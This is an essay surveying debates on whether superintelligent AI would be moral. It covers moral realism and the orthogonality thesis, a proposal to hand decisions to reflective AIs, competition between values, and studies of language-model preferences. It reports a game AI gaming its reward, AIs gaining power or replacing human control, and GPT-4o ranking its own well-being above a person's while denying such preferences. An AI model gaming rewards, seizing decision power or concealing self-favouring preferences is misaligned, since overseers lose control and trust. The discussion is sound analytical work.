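Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon assumes that an AI would understand "better" only in terms of its own goal. If moral realism is true, "better" might have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and a superintelligence might discover it. Häggström had raised this possibility earlier as an objection to Bostrom's view. The argument needs three premises:

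1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which moral claims are true.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

If all three hold, a superintelligence that learned the moral truth would act morally whatever goal its makers had given it. The third premise is a strong form of moral internalism, since it does not allow other motives to outweigh a moral judgement. A superintelligence might also be able to learn the moral truth but never do so. For example, a paperclip maximiser that foresaw how moral knowledge would change it would have a reason to avoid moral inquiry.

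Häggström calls this set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, and notes how benign the universe would be if it did, since any matter arranged intelligently enough would strive for the good. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he had considered moral realism and several other possible weaknesses in the orthogonality thesis and related ideas, and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". He thinks the chance that the premises are true lowers the risk from superintelligence but does not remove it.

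Even if a superintelligence would discover and follow the good, humans might not survive. Suppose the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Dung thinks that if human extinction were the best outcome, people probably ought not to resist it.

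Dung's own objection is to the third premise. Many internalists hold that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But he grants the strongest version of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral.

He asks the reader to consider amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but feel no pull to act on it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and never follows it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. By "wrong", the professor may mean only what other people call wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into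 paperclips. Strong internalism implies that this announcement was not a genuine moral judgement, but it doesn't rule out the killing, so, as Dung points out, it is no comfort to the victims.

Dung's point moves the doubt from the third premise of the numbered argument to the second. If knowing a moral truth requires being motivated by it, intelligence may not be enough for moral knowledge. Häggström's argument would then need another reason to think a superintelligence would acquire the right motives.

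Realism and internalism each have many supporters among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, compared with 45% for externalism.

From these figures alone, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two opinions were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the overlap smaller. In addition, many internalists hold one of the weaker versions of internalism, which do not support the third premise. Support for the whole argument is therefore probably well below what the figure for either view suggests.

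### What would refute the thesis

According to Dung, undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks neither of the two arguments for a moral superintelligence is meant to show this. The first confuses goals with the ability to achieve them, and the second rests on the assumption that having certain abilities causes an agent to have certain goals.

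He also sees some evidence for the thesis in reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The designers choose the rule that awards the score, called the reward function, and can train a system to do very well on almost any such rule, including pointless ones. Some AIs that play video games have learned to collect points endlessly by going in circles instead of playing the game as its makers intended. If the reward function sets the AI's final goal, then its goal and its skill are independent.

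Dung recognises the limits of this evidence. Going round in circles is much simpler than running a civilisation, and he leaves open whether designers could teach an AI to handle the full range of real-world tasks using an arbitrary reward function. It is also unclear whether his reasoning applies to other training methods. Railton's hypothesis could become the kind of refutation Dung asks for if, for example, an AI could learn to deal skilfully with people only by coming to care about them, but nobody has shown this.

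*General purpose intelligence* separates two ways the thesis could fail. There might be some goals that no superintelligence built by humans could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a small set of goals. The second claim, called convergence, is the one that would reassure people, but it is much harder to believe. It would have to hold even for builders who knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. For instance, a dictator who wanted an AI that ignored morality would have to fail every time, however skilled his engineers were. The paper also challenges the idea that, if builders fail to give an AI the goals they intended, their mistakes would all lead to the same morality rather than to a wide variety of strange goals.

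Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström a view between the extremes, in which reflection might lead AIs to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they start. Humans would then need to start an AI close enough to a good set for reflection to lead it there.

### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, relies on a similar hope. It argues that people should deliberately build AIs that think hard about morality and change their priorities in response to good arguments, and that these AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they have met certain conditions, an arrangement known as handoff.

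This view does not imply that AI becomes moral by default. Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad, and also worries about profit-maximising AIs with no moral aims. The proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis and even gets some support from it, because if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, it could have the goal of finding out what is best and doing it (concern for the good *de dicto*).

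The case for handing control to AI is that it could be more virtuous, more competent and faster than humans. Evolution produced humans without regard to morality, but people can build AIs with moral aims, so AIs could be more compassionate or honourable than humans can be. A superintelligence would also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to stop rivals from wasting the resources of space in competition, or how to protect a civilisation spread across galaxies from a small group with dangerous technology. Some threats may also require faster decisions than humans can make.

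Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude, Anthropic's AI, were coherent enough to be president, Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This impression comes from how AIs answer questions, which doesn't establish how they would act if they held power.

The proposal sets six conditions. First, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, such as consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved. Second, they must be good at philosophy and genuinely interested in moral truth, which should sometimes lead them to views that no human holds. Third, they must be unwilling to lock in their present values without strong reason to think them correct. Fourth, their preferences must be coherent and change only for good reasons, which Bentham's Bulldog says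 is not true of current AIs. Fifth, they must be intelligent enough for the decisions they make, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most decisions. Sixth, they must have proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advised for a time on bigger decisions.

The second condition is probably the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing tests and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but also predicts that the right moral view will look bizarre. Philosophers might therefore reject a true answer, or be impressed by a false one that suited their intuitions. Running a company well is good evidence of an AI's competence, but little evidence that it has the right view of how many people there should be. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that checking moral answers is difficult and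 leaves most of the problem to a later essay.

A more cautious arrangement would keep humans in charge and use AIs as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would ignore the most important advice, just as those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But this assumes that the AIs would be better at ethics than humans, which is in dispute. A beginner can tell that Carlsen is good at chess because anyone can check who won a game and he has a long record of winning, but no such record exists for recognising an expert in ethics.

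The proposal includes some protection against mistakes and abuse. If handoff happens early, a legal process should allow humans to take back control. Governments could also require the leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, to prevent any one company or government from seizing power through its own AI. This would help against an AI that served only its makers, but less against an error that all the AIs shared, perhaps because they had learned from similar data.

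If there are moral truths, the AIs would pursue whatever is best. Otherwise, they would compromise among the views that humans would reach after ideal reflection, weighting each view by its number of supporters. Suppose half of all people would come to believe that a population's value is its total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would think an extra life good only if its welfare passed some threshold. The AIs would then decide as though each group held a proportional share of seats in a parliament. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best outcome, and that a future without any such guidance would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

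### Whether reflection leads to agreement

In the Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring people to the right view and make them act on it. Their argument is meant to work whether or not there are moral truths.

If moral realism is true, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien, because nothing ensures it matches what people already want. People could accept it and remain unmoved if moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate (externalism), or avoid learning it if they do (internalism). A superintelligent adviser might be unable to help, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection might not persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian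 priest in 2500 BCE.

They still think agreement is more likely if realism is true than if it is false. A realist might go further and deny that the moral truth would be so alien. If human moral intuitions are a fairly good guide to morality, the correct view should have much in common with them.

If there are no moral truths independent of minds, people who reflect carefully must still settle many questions that the facts leave open, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters. For example, two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They must still agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Without moral truths independent of minds, nothing in the experiences themselves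 determines how valuable each one is. The two people may also disagree about how to reflect, such as whether to give up a strong intuition for a simpler theory.

Small differences of this kind matter a great deal if nearly all value depends on hitting a narrow target, as Forethought believes. They matter much less if a common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future. Two people could then disagree about which experiences are best and each still be happy with the other's world.

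People today agree on the value of many things, such as health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants would both favour curing diseases. But once technology could give each of them exactly what they valued, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would think a poor life. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

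MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by comparing reflection to a partly random walk through a space of possible moral views. Everyone starts at about the same point. Two people must still be close together after walking ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If they walk in straight lines just one degree apart, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Forethought suggests that people are still near the start because they have done so little moral reflection. In future they may also alter their own minds and consult AI advisers with very different personalities, which could send them in very different directions.

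The random-walk picture explains why present agreement is poor evidence of future agreement, but it doesn't show that people's values will drift apart. That depends on how random the changes in their values are. If much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, or if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, people's values may converge.

Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted democracy and equal rights for women. This may not show that people tend to discover and follow the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people judge this history by modern values, which the same history produced, so it is unsurprising that the changes look like progress. Values might also have developed differently, becoming less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World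 War. Perhaps liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies to grow, in which case they may lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value.

By some standards, the world has also got worse. A utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy people might regret that families have become so small. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Earlier victims of injustice won much of their progress by campaigning for themselves, which chickens cannot do. Digital minds designed never to complain could not do it either.

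Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much most people want for themselves. A very rich person with even a weak wish to do good could then spend most of their money on it. But today's billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they have about $16 trillion in total, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People who run out of selfish uses for their money might also spend it on something like collecting galaxies rather than on the right causes.

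If people would not act on the moral truth even when they knew it, Bentham's Bulldog has a further reason to want AIs to decide. The other half of Forethought's argument is a problem for the proposed compromise. If different ways of reflecting lead to different views, the number of seats each view gets in the parliament depends on the way of reflecting, and somebody has to choose it before the AIs can begin. If realism is true, that problem disappears, but people must be willing to give power to AIs that will probably do things they find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept something similar when they leave the future to later generations, whose values they cannot predict. But people die and have to leave the world to their descendants, whereas they can decide not to hand it to machines.

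## The view that competition decides which values last

Even if engineers learn to build AIs that do exactly what their owners want, and people never hand over control, good values could still lose because people or AIs with other values might compete better. Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on this problem in July 2025 called "Can goodness compete?" He starts from the worry that power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, so anyone who gives up some goodness for more power becomes more likely to win. If this happens often enough, those who gave up the most goodness may end up controlling the future.

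The things he says might disappear include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He compares them to holidays in a very demanding job, where the employer allows only as many as are needed to keep the staff working. If unconscious workers could do the same work more cheaply, a firm that insisted on conscious ones would fall behind.

### Labour, values and the things valued

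Carlsmith is sure that humans will be outcompeted as workers, because he thinks that once technology is advanced enough, a biological human will hardly ever be the most efficient way to get a job done. Some people expect lasting demand for human priests and poets, but he points out that it would have to come from humans who could still pay.

Carlsmith thinks human values could stay competitive after human labour no longer is. He separates labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. The parents don't need to be good at fighting. Similarly, people might use AIs to earn money and win wars, then spend the proceeds on whatever they care about, though Carlsmith finds this picture strange.

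An AI that serves human values may be more expensive to build, or worse at its task, than one that pursues clicks, because clicks are easier to measure than goodness. Researchers call this disadvantage an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes that the tax has fallen to zero and asks whether some values would still be a handicap, however faithfully an AI served them.

### Races that everyone would rather avoid

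Carlsmith complains that writers often confuse such handicaps with another problem, in which competition leaves all the competitors worse off than necessary. For example, two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, although both would prefer small ones and more money for other things. This is hard to prevent, but everyone involved wants to prevent it, and he hopes better technology will make promises easier to keep.

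In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that rivals with different values may each expect to gain more by compromising than by fighting for everything. For example, if two equal rivals fight over a galaxy and the war destroys 30% of it, each can expect half of the remaining 70%, or 35%. If they divide the galaxy peacefully, each gets 50%.

Earlier writers had described both problems. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined two ways evolution among advanced minds could remove what people care about while producing great intelligence. In one, minds running on computers gradually replace their own parts with efficient standard modules until nobody conscious is left. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up play, art and humour. Humans may enjoy these partly as ways to show others their health and talent, and minds that could prove their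 abilities more easily would not need them. Bostrom feared that minds that cared only about multiplying would come to outnumber those that cared about anything else.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) mathematically models this kind of selection in space. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to know what a region would look like long after alien colonists had passed through it. In the model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at a star, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so each one belongs to whoever lands first.

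Suppose each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. Near the front of the wave, where most stars are still empty, the number of colonies then grows by a factor of N/A each generation. If this ratio were 3, colonists could launch their seeds sooner or send them further and still more than replace themselves. Those who did would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until the ratio fell to 1, when colonists would have no spare growth left to give up for speed. A colony at the front that then spent resources on anything other than spreading would, on average, fail to replace itself.

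So many seeds die at the front that toughness becomes extremely valuable. By Hanson's calculation, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fell behind kept the preferences that had taken their ancestors to the front, they would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

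Carlsmith cites this race as an example of waste that all the competitors regret, but that describes the start of the race better than the end. Once selection has filled the front with colonists who value speed for its own sake, they have nothing to regret and no reason to sign a treaty.

Hanson's result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, on colonies making their own decisions, and on the wave having travelled far enough for the fastest to take the lead. His model leaves out agreements between colonies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants treat their surroundings will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they coordinate little on larger scales.

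### The strategy-stealing assumption

Mathematicians have proved that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, since an extra mark is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. Christiano supposes that AIs with the wrong goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then expect to get 99% of the influence over the future. Taylor's argument divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, all hundred parties should end up with equal influence.

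This works only if the humans can copy whatever the AIs do. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of influence, which they can use as they like. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against a paperclip maximiser. The utilitarian can gather resources in exactly the same way, and needs to behave differently only at the end, by making happiness instead of paperclips.

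Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai pointed out that equal influence does not guarantee a good outcome. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and argued that an AI that respected its owner's mistakes would do worse than one that pursued its goals without interference. Christiano answered that the owner need not understand the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, the owner could tell it to make money and to keep the owner in control of the company and its profits.

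Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is a power maximiser, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake. He calls such values "locust-like", though he came to regret the word because it suggests a pest. A paperclip maximiser wants galaxies to turn them into paperclips, so it would agree not to waste them. A power maximiser might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill that galaxy with good lives could copy this strategy, but doing so would use up the galaxy.

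A civilisation that refuses to copy it could lose just as much. Suppose two civilisations start ten light years apart, one spreads 1% faster, and each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. If the faster one can fly past its rival's territory, the slower one ends up with a ball of space about 1,000 light years across, a tiny part of the Milky Way. If it were only a trillionth slower, the ball would be far larger than the part of the universe anyone can ever reach, and the slower civilisation would get almost half of that part.

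The handicap may be closer to a trillionth if the civilisation's probes only have to carry a record of what the resources are for. A probe already needs an enormous store of technical knowledge, and an instruction to build a good society at the end would add almost nothing to it. The civilisation could expand at full speed until no more galaxies were within reach, and only then start using what it had claimed. It would lose to the power maximiser only to the extent that burning galaxies really made expansion faster, and nobody knows whether it would.

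Good values may also forbid some ways of competing. A rival may be willing to lie and steal, or the most effective strategy may involve exploitation or tyranny that a good agent would hate to create. An honest agent benefits from being trusted, but only where agents have to deal with each other repeatedly and can tell who is honest. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from the success of liberal democracies, since a century or so of evidence covers very few of the possible political systems. Forethought suggests that any economic advantage liberal values have had may also disappear with the need for human labour.

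Having frail humans to protect is another handicap. Feeding and housing them might take a tiny fraction of an advanced civilisation's wealth, but an enemy could threaten them, and a rival without such dependants would have nothing comparable to lose.

Making sure that one's successors keep one's values also takes resources. An agent that didn't care what its successors valued could save the resources needed to check them. Machines might need few resources for this, since they can compare many copies of a file and correct any errors. But a mind that learns and reflects may come to interpret its instructions differently even if nobody changes a word of them, and checking for that would be harder.

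Some values may also be easier to spread than others, so a group could lose members and their property through persuasion, without any fighting. Carlsmith adds that agents who reflect less may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on his talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes. If everyone starts from Earth and travels at the same top speed, anyone who stops to think for a century will reach each star after someone else has claimed it.

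Carlsmith concedes that he can pick whichever opponent best illustrates a handicap. Some possible value system almost certainly has an advantage over good ones, but it matters only if that system will exist and have enough power to use its advantage. He also points out that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he thinks there is a steady pressure towards power-maximising values, because an agent that starts to want money or weapons for their own sake may gather more of them. On that view, something like a power maximiser could appear without anyone setting out to build one.

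### How a small gap in growth adds up

Two groups with different values could start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth could grow slightly faster every year because it spends less on the things that make life good. After *t* years, the ratio of their wealth would be about e^(*gt*), where *g* is the gap between their annual growth rates. The slower group has 1% of the total when this ratio reaches 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so with a gap of 0.1 percentage points (0.001), this takes about 4,600 years.

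| Slower system's share of the total | Gap of 0.1 points a year | Gap of 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 years | 220 years |
| 1% | 4,600 years | 460 years |
| 0.1% | 6,900 years | 690 years |

These times are short compared with the age of the universe, so a small handicap can seem fatal. But the example assumes that the gap lasts for the whole period, that the slower side never copies the faster one, and that no wealth passes between them. It also assumes that both can keep growing exponentially, which is hard to believe. At 2% a year, even the slower side would be about 10⁴⁰ times as rich after 4,600 years. In that time no ship could have travelled more than 4,600 light years, a range that contains fewer than ten billion stars, and the Sun gives off roughly 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity uses. Wealth would therefore have to grow by far more than the energy supply could.

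*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation cannot be exponential, because each colonist takes up space. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, its volume grows only as the cube of time. If the two systems had claimed everything within reach after 500 years, and neither could take anything from the other, their shares would stay fixed from then on. The slower system would keep 38% if the gap had been 0.1 points, but only 0.7% if it had been one point. A limit on growth therefore protects good values much better when their handicap is slight than when it is moderate.

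The table also measures shares, and the slower side's share shrinks even though it never gets poorer. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future could accept 1% of a vast total. On a linear view, in which twice the resources give twice the value, losing the other 99% would be a disaster. Even someone content with 1% would have to worry if the faster side could use its wealth to take that too.

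### Why good values might keep up

The gap could instead favor people who want to help future generations. Suppose two groups both earn 5% a year on their wealth, but one spends 2% of it a year on its own enjoyment while the other spends 1%. The more frugal group's wealth grows one percentage point faster, and the other group's share of their combined wealth falls to 1% in 460 years. People who want to help future generations have a reason to be frugal, since they don't need to spend their money before they die. Hanson's colonists are also extremely patient about any investment that keeps pace with the wave.

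A power maximiser would also be patient, though, and would save all its resources. An altruist could match it only by spending nothing on people who are suffering now, which will be hard for any altruist who cares about them.

Most humans are not very patient, so Christiano suggests counting only what people want for the long term. AIs that cared more about the distant future than people do would then have a one-time advantage, but would not grow faster in every period. If humans held 99% of resources and used a tenth of them to influence the long run, while AIs used all of their 1%, the AIs would have about 9% of the long-run influence instead of 1%. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could cost humanity much of the potential value of the universe.

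Wealth is also less of a threat if attacking is hard in space. Whoever arrives at a star first might be able to defend it with few resources, because an enemy would have to send its forces a very long way. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80% and concluded that leaving power maximisers alone would lose only about 20% of the expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. An article in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and the theory of international relations to argue that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely.

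Any advantage defenders have applies only to territory they already hold, and a slower civilisation might have claimed very little. The same commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If anyone with modest resources could start one, strong defences around each star would not help.

Agreements might be possible with more opponents than Carlsmith suggests. He says that nobody can persuade power maximisers to stop wasting resources, because they want to waste them. This is right if they value the waste itself. But an agent that wants to control as much as possible over the long run might accept a border if a war would leave it with less. It would still have to believe that the other side would respect the border for millions of years.

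Some good things may survive because they are useful. Power maximisers would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so Carlsmith expects most of them to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, their world would contain plenty of consciousness, perhaps as varied as an ecosystem. He is less sure that it would contain pleasure, and he doubts that usefulness brings beauty, since missiles are useful but not very beautiful.

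There is a stronger case that cooperation is useful. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure* includes models in which it evolves under diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something brings less benefit than the last. A hunter with more meat than he can eat loses little by sharing it, and gains a lot if his neighbour does the same for him in a bad week. But this gives him no reason to share with neighbours who will never have anything to offer in return. Carlsmith likewise warns that competition might preserve love and friendship but not kindness to the weak, and humans would be among the weak in a world run by superintelligences.

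### Losing influence while the AIs obey

Carlsmith's examples mostly take place in the distant future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence much sooner, through many small changes and without any AI plotting to take over. They point out that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore bargain by striking, refusing to fight, moving away, voting or choosing what to buy.

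As AI replaces human work and thought, these institutions need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and can police its citizens with machines, has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would cause losses in others. Firms that no longer depended on people could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and weaker governments or a changed culture would then do less to restrain the firms. Humans could end up permanently losing control of their future.

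The obvious reply is that the AIs in this story still have owners, and AIs that do what their owners want can warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. People who own shares in the AI economy would not need wages, and voters could tax the new wealth while governments still had to answer to them. By this argument, humanity could lose control only if the AIs turned out to be disloyal or people were remarkably careless.

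This is a strong reply for someone who has both wealth and a loyal AI. But many people own very little, and an AI loyal to a company may serve the company's profits against the wishes of most of the people it affects. Ownership also depends on governments willing to enforce it. And owners compete, so those who let their AIs act without supervision may do better than those who insist on understanding each decision. Christiano has a related worry that people who know how to make AI safe might still give their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

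Markets would not correct this by themselves. Carlsmith, answering a questioner who thought that competition rewards goodness, said that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Unconscious AIs trading staples and paperclips with one another could have a thriving market. Humans would benefit only as long as they had something to spend.

Carlsmith thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* appeals to people because they sense that solving alignment would leave other handicaps in place. The argument doesn't show that these handicaps would be decisive, but it does identify a source of human power, the need for human labour, that would disappear even if each AI obeyed its owner. People would have to deliberately replace it with something such as a secure share of the wealth.

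### The cost of restraining competition

If power-maximising values would win an open competition, the remedy is to keep them from competing. People could forbid anyone to create agents with such values, or limit population growth, military power, new technology or the settlement of space. Bostrom similarly argued in 2004 that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could keep evolution from removing what people value.

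Carlsmith accepts that the best futures would need much of this, at least against power maximisers, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authority would have to act against agents before they became powerful, and so before they had done any harm. It would also have to watch for rivalries within itself and prevent the wrong kinds of change without preventing all growth and learning.

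People who call for more control usually picture their favourite version, but they may get a different one. Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence and a uniform culture among the possible results. He also mentions the faults of guilds and monopolies, which keep out newcomers who would do better. Lock-in, which fixes values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them, raises its own moral objections.

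We can use the commenter's figure of 20% to estimate roughly how reliable the controls would have to be. Suppose that open competition would lose a fifth of the future's value, that successful controls would preserve all of the value, and that failed controls would leave none. Then controls would be worth having only if their chance of failing were below one in five. Someone who expects power maximisers to take nearly everything would accept a much higher chance of failure. Aliens complicate the choice, because a civilisation that had restrained itself might meet one that had not, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any other civilisation to be within reach.

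Central control need not mean a ruler. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which he interprets broadly enough to include basic values that all advanced cultures might come to share, or a moral code that might spread everywhere and enforce itself. Such a code could tell its followers to favour one another, so that anyone who broke it would lose partners and protection. This would avoid giving one government power over everyone, but a bad universal code could be just as stifling. It would also work only while its followers had more to offer than an outsider could take by force, so they would need to agree on it before any power maximiser had grown too strong to exclude.

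## What today's AI systems show about inherited values

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith were writing mostly about AIs that nobody has built, but researchers can now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. If AI can pick up human values this way, these models should already show signs of it.

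*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models absorb human values from text along with everything else they learn, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. Heylighen also argues that they have no goals of their own. Natural selection has given animals drives such as thirst because they must keep themselves alive, but a language model takes its goals from its user, so in his view it has no motive to deceive or dominate people. The remaining challenge is to get models to apply the values they have learned.

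### What models choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. From the answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it.

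Models do not always give the same answer, so each utility also had a spread. If the utilities of two options differ by one unit on average, and that difference has a standard deviation of one unit, the model should choose the option with the higher average about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if a single set of these averages and spreads predicts its choices well.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test measured how often preferences formed a cycle, with a model preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

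As models grew, their preferences became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this happened because the models learned from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation than intelligent minds converging on moral truth. Forethought asked whether minds with very different starting points would agree, and these models started in nearly the same place.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

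The exact ratios should be treated with some caution, because a slight preference between countries can produce a large ratio if a model's utility depends only weakly on the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *a* measures how strongly utility depends on the number of lives and *b* how much the model favours the country. Suppose two countries have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by 0.5. If *a* is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.6 in the other, but if *a* is 0.2, it is worth about 12. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities would be troubling even if the ratios were small.

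It is unclear what these results mean for value fragility. GPT-4o gave some lives too little weight, but not zero. In the website example, giving two goods a tenth of their proper weight reduced utility by less than a quarter of its maximum. But a small total loss could still be a large loss for the people whose lives are underweighted.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for something like the values Carlsmith fears. Larger models tended to oppose outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion more strongly, although a few capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured gaining power in other ways, and many moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied. Competition could favour the models with the strongest preference for power, so Carlsmith's worry does not depend on what the typical model prefers.

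### How the setting changes the answers

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of this work with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suspected that a model's preferences might depend on its task, so they had each model choose between outcomes either with no stated purpose or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

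The setting affected models' answers much more than the wording did. In one experiment, models compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting significantly altered the answers in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing how much randomness the model used did so in 5%.

In another experiment, models chose between 50 of the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues had used. The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of nearly two.

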